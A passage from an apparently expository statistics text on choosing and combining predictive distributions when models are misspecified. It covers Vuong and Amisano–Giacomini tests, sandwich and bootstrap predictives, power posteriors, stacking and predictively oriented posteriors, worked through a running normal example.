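An estimate of risk is very noisy. In the running example with ten observations, the deviance at θ* has a standard deviation of 8.9, more than twice the optimism of 4. Kitagawa notes that the variance of this noise grows in proportion to n. Much of the noise is common to all candidates, because an extreme outcome raises every model's deviance. Forecasters should therefore look at the noise in the difference between two models.

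Vuong's 1989 test does this for the data used for fitting. Let dᵢ be the log density that one fitted model gave to yᵢ minus the log density that the other gave. The null hypothesis is that the best members of the two families are equally close to g. If the families don't overlap, the statistic

$$z=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sqrt n\,\hat\omega}$$

is approximately standard normal under this hypothesis, where ω̂ is the standard deviation of the dᵢ.

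In the previous section's example, two models with variance 1 fix the mean at 0 and at 1, and ten observations average exactly 1. The deviance favours a mean of 1 by 10, which is overwhelming by the usual rule of thumb. With positive values favouring a mean of 1, each dᵢ is yᵢ − ½, so the sum is 5. If the sample variance is 2, the statistic is 5/√20 = 1.12. When the two models are equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction occurs about 26 per cent of the time.

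When Vuong's test compares nested models and the smaller model's best member is also the larger model's best member, the dᵢ shrink towards zero as n grows, and z is no longer normal. The weighted sum of chi-square variables from the previous section then replaces the normal distribution. Vuong proposed a preliminary test to decide which case applies, but Xiaoxia Shi showed in 2015 that the procedure doesn't always keep its stated error rate, and proposed a modified test.

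In 2007, Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini developed a test that compares two models' forecasts of new data. The forecaster estimates both models on a window of recent observations, scores their forecasts for the next outcome, moves the window forward by one step, and repeats. The test statistic is the average difference in log score divided by its standard error. The hypothesis is about forecasts from windows of a given length, including their estimation error, so the test also applies to nested models, Bayesian forecasts and data whose distribution changes over time.

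The two hypotheses can lead to opposite answers. In the earlier case with a true mean of 0.3, Vuong's approach, given enough data, favours the family that estimates the mean, because that family contains the member closest to g. But with a window of ten observations, the model that fixes the mean at 0 has the lower risk. The Amisano–Giacomini approach favours that model, which is the right choice for someone who will keep forecasting from ten observations.

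Amisano and Giacomini compared forecasts of US inflation from a linear Phillips curve, which relates inflation to economic slack, and from a version whose coefficients switch between regimes. The switching version, estimated by maximum likelihood, gave the best density forecasts. Their test also lets users give more weight to some outcomes, such as those in the tails. Later work by Cees Diks, Valentyn Panchenko and Dick van Dijk and by Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan showed that weighting the log score in this way makes it improper, so the weighted test can favour a wrong forecast over the true density.

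Many people calculate the standard error of the difference between two models' cross-validation scores from the spread of the individual leave-one-out terms. Tuomas Sivula, Måns Magnusson and colleagues studied this method in *Uncertainty in Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation based model comparison*, using theory for linear regression and simulations with several kinds of model. They found that the standard error is often too small, and that it is least reliable when the models make similar predictions or are misspecified, or when there are few data. For models with similar predictions, the distribution of the estimation error can stay skewed however large the sample.

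In the running example, suppose that the true mean is 0, and compare the model that fixes the mean at 0 with the one that estimates it. In a large sample, let X = nȳ²/2, which follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Over n new outcomes, the fixed model's real advantage is X nats, and leave-one-out estimates it as about 2 − X. Both average 1, so the estimate is unbiased, but it falls as the real advantage rises. When the sample mean happens to be far from 0, the model that estimates the mean looks better on the data and forecasts worse. Cross-validation selects that model in 16 per cent of data sets, the same ones in which it forecasts worst.

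The error of the estimate, 2 − 2X, has a standard deviation of 2.8 nats, while the usual standard error averages only 1.6. Neither number changes as n grows. A common rule, based on work by Sivula and colleagues, is that a difference of less than 4 nats (8 on the deviance scale) is small and that the standard error is unreliable with fewer than about 100 observations.

Many published comparisons fall below this threshold. The 2025 paper on DIC compares two similar models for yes-or-no outcomes, a logit and a probit, on the employment of 753 American women. The DIC is 921.34 for the logit model and 921.40 for the probit model, and Li and colleagues conclude that the logit model is slightly better. The difference of 0.06 in DIC is 0.03 nats for the whole sample.

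## Which predictive distribution has the lowest risk when the model is wrong?

One fitted model can give several forecasts. In the running example with ten observations, the plug-in predictive has a risk of 0.507 for one new outcome, while the posterior predictive from the same model and data has a risk of 0.402. Statisticians have known since 1975 that averaging over the posterior is the better choice when the model is correct, but when it is wrong, the best choice depends on how J compares with H and on how many outcomes the forecast covers.

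### The case for averaging

John Aitchison gave the classic argument in 1975. Suppose the forecaster believes that some member of the family produces the data, and that the posterior gives the probability of each. The expected divergence of any forecast q then splits into two parts:

$$\int \mathrm{KL}\left[p(\cdot\mid\theta),q\right]p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta=\int \mathrm{KL}\left[p(\cdot\mid\theta),p(\cdot\mid y)\right]p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta+\mathrm{KL}\left[p(\cdot\mid y),q\right].$$

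Here p(·|y) is the posterior predictive. Only the last term involves q, and it is zero only when q = p(·|y). Because the log score is proper, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what they believe about the next outcome, which here is the posterior predictive. But the expectation is over members of the family, and if the model is wrong, the true distribution is not one of them.

Normal data show how much averaging gains when the model is right. Suppose there are k quantities with unknown means and known variance σ², and that the forecaster has n observations of each and wants to forecast m more. The forecasts differ only in what they imply for the average of the m new observations. The plug-in predictive gives this average a variance of σ²/m, while the posterior predictive with a flat prior gives it σ²/m + σ²/n. The real average squared distance between the old and new sample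 means is also σ²/m + σ²/n. Putting these into the formula for two normal densities gives

$$\text{Risk}_{\text{plug-in}}=\frac{km}{n},\qquad \text{Risk}_{\text{posterior}}=k\ln\left(1+\frac{m}{n}\right).$$

After ten observations, averaging over the uncertainty in the mean lowers the risk per mean only from 0.1 to 0.095 for one new observation, but from 1 to 0.693 for ten. This uncertainty matters more for a long future sample because an error in the mean shifts the forecasts of all its outcomes in the same direction.

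*Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback-Leibler loss* (George, Liang and Xu, 2006) proves that no forecast has a lower worst-case risk than the flat-prior posterior predictive in this problem. With three or more means, though, some priors that pull the estimated means towards a chosen point give a forecast whose risk is never higher than the flat-prior forecast's and is lower for some values of the means. These improved forecasts are still posterior predictives. According to *Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008), every forecast that can't be improved on in this way is Bayesian, so no plug-in forecast is among them.

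Fumiyasu Komaki extended the argument beyond normal models in 1996. Komaki (2015), in *Asymptotic Properties of Bayesian Predictive Densities*, restates the result that in large samples some predictive density beats the plug-in unless the model's "mean mixture curvature" is zero. Roughly, this curvature measures how far an average of nearby members lies outside the family. In the family of normal densities with a fixed variance, the average of two members with different means isn't a member. For a single rainy or dry day, averaging forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 gives 0.7, which is already in the family.

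### The sandwich posterior

When the model is wrong, the posterior has the wrong width, because in large samples its covariance is H⁻¹/n rather than the sandwich covariance. In the running example with n = 10, a 95 per cent interval from the posterior contains the true mean in only 83 per cent of data sets.

Ulrich Müller proposed a repair in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* (2013). The forecaster replaces the posterior with an artificial one, a normal distribution centred on θ̂ with the sandwich covariance:

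$$p_s(\theta\mid y)=N\left(\hat\theta,\;\frac{H^{-1}JH^{-1}}{n}\right).$$

Müller showed that replacing the posterior with p_s generally lowers the large-sample risk of decisions about the pseudo-true parameter. Li, Wu and colleagues forecast by averaging the model's densities over p_s, and they call the result the sandwich predictive distribution.

In the running example, all three forecasts are normal and centred on the sample mean ȳ, and differ only in variance. The table also shows the risks when the true variance is 0.5 instead of 2, which makes the model too wide rather than too narrow. The risks are for one new outcome after ten observations, and the sandwich uses the true value of J.

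| Forecast | Its variance, if truth is 2 | Risk | Its variance, if truth is 0.5 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1 | 0.507 | 1 | 0.243 |
| Posterior predictive | 1.1 | 0.402 | 1.1 | 0.288 |
| Sandwich predictive | 1.2 | 0.323 | 1.05 | 0.266 |
| Best normal forecast centred on ȳ | 2.2 | 0.095 | 0.55 | 0.095 |

Averaging over θ can only widen a forecast. When the true distribution has variance 2, the model is too narrow, so any widening helps, and the sandwich widens more than the posterior does. When the true distribution has variance 0.5, the plug-in forecast is already too wide, and averaging makes it worse.

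The gain from averaging in the first case is therefore mostly accidental. If the model's variance were right, the posterior predictive's risk would be only 0.005 lower than the plug-in's. Here it is 0.105 lower because the allowance for uncertainty about the mean happens to make up for some of the missing noise. That allowance shrinks with more data. With 100 observations the three risks are 0.327, 0.317 and 0.307, and the last is about the same as the floor.

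### Three risk formulas

Li, Wu and colleagues derive large-sample risks for a forecast of n replicate outcomes. Leaving out the term that depends only on g, and writing D for the expected deviance on the fitted data and T for the penalty trace tr(JH⁻¹), the risks are

$$\text{plug-in: }D+2T,\qquad\text{posterior: }D+T+k\ln2,$$

$$\text{sandwich: }D+T+\ln\left|JH^{-1}+I\right|-\mathrm{tr}\left[(J-H)(H+HJ^{-1}H)^{-1}\right],$$

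where I is the identity matrix. The formulas are easier to compare after subtracting D + T, which is the expected deviance of the forecast at θ*. The remainder is the cost of estimation. It is T for the plug-in, k ln 2 for the posterior predictive, and for the sandwich predictive

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\ln(1+\lambda_i)-\frac{\lambda_i(\lambda_i-1)}{1+\lambda_i}\right],$$

where the λ's are again the eigenvalues of JH⁻¹.

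The posterior predictive's excess risk over the forecast at θ* doesn't depend on J. In the running example, the forecast at θ* gives the mean of the n new outcomes a variance of 1/n, but the real variance is 2/n, twice as much. The posterior predictive gives the mean a variance of 2/n, and its real average squared error is 4/n, again twice as much. Because the errors are equally large relative to each forecast's variance, the risks differ only by the log of the ratio of the two forecast variances, ln 2.

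Each term in the sandwich formula is largest at λ = 1, where it equals ln 2. The sandwich predictive therefore never has a higher large-sample risk than the posterior predictive, as Li, Wu and colleagues prove.

They also state that the posterior predictive beats the plug-in when the trace T is at least k. This condition is sufficient, but their formulas imply a weaker one: the posterior predictive has the lower risk whenever T exceeds k ln 2, or about 0.69k. When T equals k, as it does for a correct model, the posterior predictive's risk is lower by 0.307 per parameter.

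The threshold does approach k when the forecast covers a single outcome. For m new outcomes, the plug-in costs Tm/n and the posterior predictive costs k ln(1 + m/n), so averaging wins if

$$T>k\,\frac{n}{m}\ln\left(1+\frac{m}{n}\right).$$

With n = 10 and one parameter, the right-hand side is 0.95 for one new outcome, 0.69 for ten and 0.24 for a hundred. If the trace is 0.8, the plug-in has lower risk for the next outcome, but averaging over the posterior has lower risk for the next ten outcomes taken together.

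Li, Wu and colleagues argue that the trace exceeds k in most applications, because robust standard errors are usually larger than ordinary ones. That is a common pattern in applied work, but it isn't a theorem, and their own regression example can be made to violate it. In that example, yᵢ is βxᵢ plus noise with variance σᵢ², and the model assumes the average variance σ² everywhere. Write Q for the average of xᵢ² and V for the average of σᵢ²xᵢ². The error in the fitted slope has variance V/(nQ²), so the expected sum of squared errors on new outcomes at the same x's is

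$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\sigma_i^2+x_i^2\,\frac{V}{nQ^2}\right)=n\sigma^2+\frac{V}{Q}.$$

Dividing by σ² gives a plug-in cost of V/(σ²Q), which is the trace. (The paper's formula for this step omits the square on the errors, and its last formula has σ² where σ⁻² belongs. The values below come from the corrected versions.)

In the earlier case, x is 1 for half of the observations and 3 for the other half, with noise variances of 1 and 3. The formulas are exact in this regression, so the risks hold for every even sample size.

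| Where the noise is larger | Trace | Plug-in | Posterior | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At x = 3 | 1.4 | 1.400 | 0.693 | 0.642 |
| At x = 1 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.693 | 0.620 |

Li, Wu and colleagues expect the sandwich to be best and the plug-in worst, and that order holds in the first row. In the second row the plug-in is best, but only by less than 0.1 on the deviance scale for the whole sample, whereas it loses by about 0.7 in the first row. A forecaster who can't estimate the trace would therefore lose little by averaging.

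The sandwich isn't the best possible width either. Suppose that the forecaster in the running example averages over a normal distribution for θ with centre ȳ and variance w. If the true variance is s, the mean of m new outcomes really misses ȳ by s/m + s/n on average, in squared terms, and the forecast expects 1/m + w. The risk is lowest when the two agree, which requires

$$w=\frac{s}{n}+\frac{s-1}{m}.$$

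The first part is the sandwich variance. The second part corrects for the model's wrong noise variance, and it becomes negligible only when m is very large. With s = 2 and n = 10, the best w is 1.2 for one new outcome and 0.3 for ten, compared with 0.2 for the sandwich. The sandwich correctly describes the uncertainty about θ*, but it doesn't correct the model's noise variance, which also matters when forecasting a few outcomes. If s is less than 1, the formula can give a negative w, and then no averaging improves on the plug-in.

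### Bootstrap prediction

Fushiki (2005), in *Bootstrap prediction and Bayesian prediction under misspecified models*, studied a forecast that is almost the same as the sandwich predictive distribution in large samples. The forecaster refits the model to many data sets resampled from the original and averages the resulting densities. Leo Breiman had introduced this kind of averaging in 1996 as "bagging". Twenty years after Fushiki's paper, Li, Wu and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had used the sandwich predictive distribution before.

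The method works when the model is wrong because the resampled data come from a distribution close to g. The estimates therefore have roughly the sandwich covariance, and we don't have to calculate J or H.

Fushiki compares the risks for one new outcome, and cites a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira for the Bayesian one. On the scale of twice the KL divergence, the costs of estimation are approximately

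$$\text{plug-in: }\frac{\sum\lambda_i}{n},\qquad\text{posterior: }\frac{k}{n},\qquad\text{bootstrap: }\frac{\sum(2\lambda_i-\lambda_i^2)}{n}.$$

The posterior predictive's risk exceeds the bootstrap predictive's by Σ(λᵢ − 1)²/n, so the bootstrap predictive has lower risk whenever J differs from H. In the running example with n = 10, this formula gives a difference of 0.1, while the exact difference between the posterior and sandwich predictives is 0.08. For a true variance of 0.5, the formula gives 0.025 and the exact difference is 0.022.

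The table shows the risks for a model with one parameter. The risks for one new outcome are multiplied by n. The bootstrap and the sandwich have the same large-sample risk.

| J/H | Plug-in, one outcome or n | Posterior, one outcome | Sandwich, one outcome | Posterior, n outcomes | Sandwich, n outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.693 | 0.572 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
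| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.432 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | −8 | 0.693 | −0.791 |

A negative cost means that the forecast beats the best member of the family, which happens when the model is much too narrow.

Fushiki's theorem compares the bootstrap only with the posterior predictive, and the first row shows why this matters. One numerical example fits a gamma distribution with a fixed shape to lognormal data. The bootstrap beats the posterior predictive in both versions, but J/H is 0.19 in one and 0.57 in the other, so by the formulas above the plug-in would beat both forecasts in each case. Another example fits a straight line through the origin to a curve, with the noise variance fixed at its true value. The misfit adds to the scatter of the errors, so J exceeds H and the bootstrap beats the plug-in as well as the posterior predictive.

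The bootstrap and the sandwich also have to estimate the scatter from the data. In the running example with ten observations, a sandwich predictive that uses the sample variance in place of J has a risk of about 0.34, compared with 0.323 when J is known. The estimated version's risk is still lower than the posterior predictive's 0.402.

Fushiki recommends the bootstrap when the model is moderately wrong and there is no strong prior information, but notes that a badly wrong model should be replaced. Fushiki had not tested the method on real problems.

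### Evidence from criteria

Li, Wu and colleagues turn their risk formulas into criteria by replacing J and H with estimates. In simulations with the logarithmic curve and polynomial models from earlier sections, they take each criterion's value for the model it selects and average it across 1,000 data sets. With 500 observations, the posterior predictive's average is 1.69 lower than the plug-in's on the deviance scale, and the sandwich's is another 0.08 lower.

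The 2025 paper by Li, Mallick and colleagues applies the same approach to variational Bayes, which quickly approximates the posterior when there is too much data to sample from it. The method picks the distribution in a simple class that is closest to the posterior in KL divergence. This divergence is averaged under the candidate distribution rather than the posterior, which tends to make the result too narrow. If the class treats the parameters as independent, a common choice, the variational posterior has approximately the covariance (H^d)⁻¹/n, where H^d keeps only the diagonal of H.

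The variational approximation hardly changes the estimate at the centre of the posterior, so the variational plug-in has the same large-sample risk as the ordinary one. Its criterion, VDIC_M, adds twice the estimated trace to the deviance. The criterion for the variational posterior predictive, VPIC, has a longer penalty that also depends on H^d. Suppose that a correct model has two parameters and that H has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. For n new outcomes, the risk is 2 for the plug-in and 1.39 for the exact posterior predictive. The variational posterior predictive has a higher risk than the exact one, 1.67, because it ignores the correlation between the parameters.

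The simulation uses the logarithmic curve again, with sample sizes from 500 to 1,000,000 and 1,000 replications at each size. The table gives the average value of each criterion for the model it selected.

| Observations | VPIC | VDIC_M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,421.24 | 1,421.77 | 0.53 |
| 5,000 | 14,195.15 | 14,195.65 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 28,388.18 | 28,388.66 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 283,826.18 | 283,826.60 | 0.42 |
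| 1,000,000 | 2,837,994.46 | 2,838,003.02 | 8.56 |

Li, Mallick and colleagues conclude that VPIC leads to a much smaller expected KL divergence, but the differences are totals for the whole sample. The gain per outcome is about 0.001 with 500 observations and under 0.00001 with a million. The jump in the last row coincides with a change in the selected models. At smaller sample sizes, VPIC, VDIC_M and AIC selected models with almost the same number of coefficients, but at one million they selected 11.3, 11.1 and 10.0 on average. Such high powers of x are almost collinear, so numerical error may have contributed to the jump.

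A more serious problem is that both simulations estimate the risk by averaging the criterion itself instead of scoring the forecasts on fresh data. For a given model, VPIC and VDIC_M start from the same deviance and differ only in their penalties, so the comparison mostly shows that one penalty is smaller than the other. In the simulation by Li, Wu and colleagues, the gain of 1.69 is about what their formula gives, 0.307 for each of five or six parameters. The averages would show the same gain even if the formula were wrong for these sample sizes.

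The average criterion of the selected model also understates the risk, because selection favours models whose criterion is low by chance. Suppose that the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that AIC chooses between a model with that mean and variance and one that estimates the mean. On average, the selected model's AIC is 0.26 lower than that of the correct fixed model, but its plug-in forecast has a deviance 0.57 higher on new data. The combined error of 0.83 is larger than the difference between VPIC and VDIC_M in four of the five rows.

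Real data can give much larger differences. Li, Wu and colleagues fit a probit model with eight parameters to the women's employment data from the previous section. Their criteria are 948.8 for the plug-in, 932.7 for the posterior predictive and 921.7 for the sandwich predictive. The gap of 27 between the plug-in and the sandwich predictive would be decisive if the estimated trace of about 21.8 were reliable, but it may not be. The estimator of J allows for correlation between neighbouring observations, which makes sense for a time series but makes the result depend on row order when the data are a list of individuals. Widely used files of these data put all the working women first. If this one did too, neighbouring observations would look correlated and the estimate would be too high. Shuffling the rows and recalculating would show whether row order affected the estimate.

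### Power posteriors

A simpler way to change the posterior's width is to raise the likelihood to a power τ before combining it with the prior:

$$p_\tau(\theta\mid y)\propto p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)^{\tau}.$$

Values of τ below 1 give the data less weight and make the posterior wider. In the running example with a flat prior, the variance of θ becomes 1/(nτ). The ordinary posterior has τ = 1, the sandwich corresponds to τ = ½, and the plug-in is the limit as τ goes to infinity.

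McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that the choice of τ has almost no effect on forecasts in moderate to large samples. For any τ in a fixed range, the forecast approaches the plug-in as n grows, even when the model is wrong. When they simulated 1,000 normal data sets for each sample size and varied τ from 0.01 to 100, the distance between the forecast and the truth barely changed over a wide range of τ. In the running example with 1,000 observations, every τ between 0.5 and 2 gives a risk within 0.002 of the floor.

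Choosing τ by cross-validation doesn't help much either. In small samples it mostly selected either τ = 0, which ignores the data, or an infinite τ, which is the plug-in. McLatchie and colleagues warn against treating this as a reason to use the plug-in in general. When every day so far has been rainy, as in the earlier example, any finite τ would do better than the plug-in.

The theorem requires the posterior to concentrate around θ* as data accumulate. If τ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the posterior doesn't concentrate, and forecasts can change a lot. In the running example, the best τ for forecasting one new outcome is 1/(n + 2), which gives the forecast the correct variance and a risk of 0.001 when n = 1,000. McLatchie and colleagues note that their result doesn't cover the "coarsened" posteriors of Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson, which are designed not to concentrate.

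Such a small τ makes uncertainty about the mean stand in for noise, which works only when forecasting one outcome at a time. A joint forecast of 1,000 new outcomes with the same τ has far too much uncertainty about their common mean, which the data have determined closely. Estimation then adds 4.9 to the risk, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary posterior predictive. For a joint forecast of n outcomes, the best value is τ = 1/3 at every sample size.

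Pei-Shien Wu and Ryan Martin proposed a more direct remedy in 2021, which McLatchie and colleagues describe. It also raises the model's density for the new outcome to the power τ. In the running example, raising a normal density with variance 1 to the power ½ and rescaling it gives a normal density with variance 2, matching the true noise. The forecast for one new outcome after ten observations has variance 2.2 and a risk of 0.095, the lowest in the earlier table. If the true variance is 0.5, τ = 2 gives the same risk, because this method can narrow a forecast as well as widen it.

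These figures assume that the forecaster knows the right τ. Estimating τ amounts to estimating the variance, which the forecaster could do by adding a variance parameter to the model. With the usual flat prior on the mean and the log variance, the posterior predictive is a Student t distribution. Its risk after ten observations is 0.208 whatever the true variance, compared with 0.351 for the plug-in from the same larger model. The t forecast also has a lower risk than all three forecasts from the fixed-variance model, whether the true variance is 2 or 0.5. With only five observations and a true variance of 2, however, its risk is 0.438, while the sandwich predictive from the wrong model has a risk of 0.358.

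## Can a mixture of wrong models forecast better than the best single one?

The forecasts that averaged over θ in the previous section got their spread from uncertainty about the mean, which shrinks as data accumulate. Forecasters can also average over θ by treating it as random, with a new value for each outcome drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An outcome is then θ plus noise of variance 1, so the forecast is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the true distribution. The floor of 0.307 falls to 0, even though every density in the average has the wrong variance.

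### Why an average can beat its parts

Let Q be a probability distribution over θ, and let p_Q(y) be the average of the densities p(y|θ) weighted by Q. Jensen's inequality, which earlier showed that the KL divergence can't be negative, also gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(g,p_Q)\le\int \mathrm{KL}\left[g,p(\cdot\mid\theta)\right]Q(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The mixture is therefore never worse than its members are on average, but this doesn't guarantee that it beats the best one. In the running example, a single member has a loss of 0.307 + θ², which averages 1.307 when θ has variance 1. The mixture's loss is 0, so averaging the densities reduces the loss by 1.307, which is more than the loss added by using members worse than θ = 0. Two members already give most of the gain. An equal mixture of θ = −1 and θ = 1 has a loss of 0.022, although each alone has a loss of 1.307.

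A simple test shows when mixing helps. Start from the best member, θ*, and move a small share ε of the weight to another value θ. The average log density under g changes by about

$$\varepsilon\left(E_g\left[\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{p(y\mid\theta^*)}\right]-1\right).$$

A mixture beats the best member if, for some θ, the expected ratio of member θ's density to the best member's density is above 1 under the true distribution. If the expected ratio is never above 1, no mixture beats the best member, because ln x is at most x − 1. Suppose the members are normal with mean θ and variance 1, and the data are normal with mean 0 and variance s. The expected ratio is then e raised to θ²(s − 1)/2, so mixing helps exactly when s is above 1. If s is 0.5, the best member has a loss of 0.193, and no mixture can lower it because every mixture is at least as wide as its members.

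As with the very small powers τ in the previous section, the spread in θ can make up for missing noise only if θ varies between outcomes. If a single value drawn from N(0, 1) applies to all of the next ten outcomes, the joint forecast has a loss of 3.65, compared with 3.07 for the best single member and 0 for a mixture that draws a new θ for each outcome.

### Why the posterior doesn't find the mixture

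One can define the Bayesian posterior as the distribution Q that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\int -\ln p(y_i\mid\theta)\,Q(\theta)\,d\theta+\mathrm{KL}(Q,\pi),$$

where π is the prior. The first part is the average of the members' log scores. Spreading Q out can't improve an average beyond its best value, so this part is lowest when Q puts all its weight on the single best-fitting θ. Only the second part favours spread, and it doesn't grow with n. In the running example the posterior therefore narrows around 0, and the loss approaches 0.307.

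The effect is starker when the family has only two members, θ = −1 and θ = 1, which are equally far from g. The posterior odds in favour of θ = 1 are e raised to 2nȳ. With 100 observations, the median odds for whichever member is ahead are about 200 million to one. The Bayesian forecast is then almost identical to that member's and has a loss of 1.307, whereas an equal mixture would have a loss of 0.022. Grünwald and van Ommen give a similar example with a fair coin and a model that allows only a 0.2 or a 0.8 chance of heads, where an equal mixture would be exactly right.

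### Scoring the average instead

Stacking deals with a short list of models. David Wolpert introduced the idea in 1992 for point predictions, and Yuling Yao and colleagues applied it to Bayesian predictive distributions in 2018. The forecaster starts with the leave-one-out densities that each model gives to the observations. The next step is to find the weights, none negative and adding up to 1, that maximise

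$$\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\left\{\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)\right\},$$

where y₋ᵢ means the data without observation i. The forecast is the mixture of the K predictive distributions with these weights. With the two fixed means, the weights approach ½ each as data accumulate. Stacking needs candidates that differ in useful ways, though. It can do nothing with a single model whose forecast already sits at θ = 0.

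Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, work with a whole distribution over θ. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a type of guarantee that holds with high probability over the data. Their objective draws m values from Q, averages the m densities, and takes the log of the average:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n E_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p(y_i\mid\theta_j)\right]+\frac{1}{\beta n}\mathrm{KL}(Q,\pi).$$

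With m = 1 and β = 1, this is the criterion for the ordinary posterior. As m grows, the first part falls towards the log score of the mixture. If the software already draws several values of θ, the change can take a single line of code.

Small values of m may bring no benefit. With m = 2 in the running example, an equal mixture of θ = −1 and θ = 1 has an expected loss of 0.665, because half of the time both draws are the same member. θ = 0 has an expected loss of 0.307, so minimizing the objective would select it over this mixture.

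The theorem in the paper bounds the mixture's expected log score by this objective plus a term that doesn't depend on Q, so one can minimise the objective without knowing that term. The penalty for moving away from the prior guards against overfitting. In a toy example, Morningstar and colleagues used the same model as the running example, but drew the data from two well-separated normal humps, each with variance 4. With five observations, the divergences were 12 bits for maximum likelihood, 9.6 for the ordinary posterior and 0.38 for their method. The best single member has a divergence of 10 bits, so even with unlimited data the ordinary posterior would have stayed about 26 times as far from the truth as their method was with five observations. One data set of five points is little evidence of typical performance, but the gap is mostly due to the family, since one normal density can't cover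 two humps.

### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, argue that the bound from PAC^m-Bayes was too loose to show any advantage over the ordinary posterior. Their own method scores the mixture directly. For the log score, the predictively oriented posterior is the Q that minimises

$$-\frac{\lambda_n}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\int p(y_i\mid\theta)\,Q(\theta)\,d\theta+\mathrm{KL}(Q,\pi).$$

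This formula averages over θ before taking the logarithm, whereas the ordinary posterior takes the logarithm first. The multiplier λₙ sets the weight of the data. It equals n in the ordinary posterior, but under the theory here it should be closer to √n.

In the running example, Q would approach N(0, 1) and the forecast would approach the truth. If the model is right, Q narrows to the true θ as the ordinary posterior does. McLatchie and colleagues interpret the spread that remains as a measure of misspecification. But it gives little information about the mean. In the running example, unlimited data would show that the true mean is 0, while Q would still have a standard deviation of 1.

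The new posterior has three guarantees. First, when some mixture beats every member and n is large enough, its expected divergence is lower than that of an ordinary-type posterior built from the same score. In the limit, the margin is the difference in divergence between the best member and the best mixture, which is 0.307 here. Second, for scores that can be calculated exactly from pairs of draws, such as the CRPS, its expected divergence exceeds that of the best mixture by at most about ln n/√n. This requires the best mixing distribution to have a finite KL divergence from the prior. Third, for the log score, which must be approximated with several draws, the rate is only ln n/n^(1/3). The number of draws should grow roughly like n^(1/3) to balance the two errors, although the paper prints a formula that shrinks with n, apparently by mistake.

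These rates are slow. If the constant were 1, ln n/n^(1/3) would fall below the running example's floor of 0.153 nats only after about 700,000 observations. The rates are upper limits and real performance may be much better, but a forecaster with 500 observations can't use the theorem to decide whether to switch.

The theory also assumes that observations are independent and that the sample average of the loss is usually close to its expected value. McLatchie and colleagues call this second condition delicate for the log score. Taken literally, the condition fails in the running example, because the log score grows with the square of the outcome and large outcomes make the required expectation infinite.

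In one small experiment, the coefficient of a predictor is 2 for half of the observations and −2 for the other half. A posterior of the ordinary type settles between the two values, and its forecasts are too narrow. The new posterior puts its weight near both values. In another small experiment, McLatchie and colleagues fit a logistic curve to professional golfers' putting success at different distances. The ordinary posterior is overconfident, whereas the new one has two peaks and a better-calibrated forecast. The two peaks may correspond to two types of putting, or they may be the easiest way to adjust a curve of the wrong shape. We can't distinguish these explanations from the forecasts.

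### When the best mixture still misses

*Duality and Error for Predictively Oriented Inference*, from August 2026, explains how the weights behave. With the penalty above, the solution satisfies

$$Q(\theta)\propto\pi(\theta)\exp\left\{\frac{\lambda_n}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{p(y_i\mid\theta)}{p_Q(y_i)}\right\}.$$

A value of θ gains weight when it assigns high density to observations that the mixture assigns low density. An ordinary posterior would multiply the member's own densities, so one badly predicted outcome could eliminate a member that predicts the others very well. The test for whether mixing helps uses the same ratio of densities, with g in place of the sample.

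Because p_Q appears on both sides, a computer has to solve for it, with one unknown per observation even if θ has infinitely many possible values. Solving directly for the weights on the values of θ can involve fewer unknowns, as in the paper's numerical example, which has up to 4,096 observations but only 100 possible values of θ.

The paper's other example has three possible outcomes and a parameter θ strictly between −1 and 1. The model gives the outcomes probabilities (3 − θ² + θ)/8, (3 − θ² − θ)/8 and (1 + θ²)/4.

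| Forecast | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Single member, θ close to 1 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.209 |
| Equal mixture, θ close to −1 and 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.113 |

Mixing removes almost half of the loss. It can't remove the rest because every member, and therefore every mixture, gives the third outcome a probability below ½, while the true probability is ⅔. No permitted Q reaches the best mixture, because θ can't equal −1 or 1. As n grows, the forecasts converge to the last row of the table while Q concentrates near the ends of the range. A distribution concentrated on two points has an infinite KL divergence from a smooth prior, so the rate that McLatchie and colleagues prove for the best mixture doesn't cover this case. The 2026 paper still proves convergence by splitting the error into four sources: the finite sample,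 the limit on how far Q may move from the prior, the penalty itself, and inexact computation. With a suitable penalty, the excess is of order 1/√n.

In the numerical example, the true distribution is partly a heavy-tailed Student t, and the members are normal densities with standard deviation 0.3. The best mixture of the 100 members has a loss of 0.040. It follows the centre closely but can't reproduce the tails, because the normals have centres in a limited range.

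### Forecasts that insure against estimation error

A forecaster can use a density outside the family without trying to match the best mixture. The sample minmax predictor of Mourtada and Gaïffas is designed to do nearly as well as the best single member, whatever g is. For each possible outcome y, it adds y to the data, refits the model by maximum likelihood, and takes the density that the refitted model gives to y. It then rescales the resulting curve so that the total area is 1.

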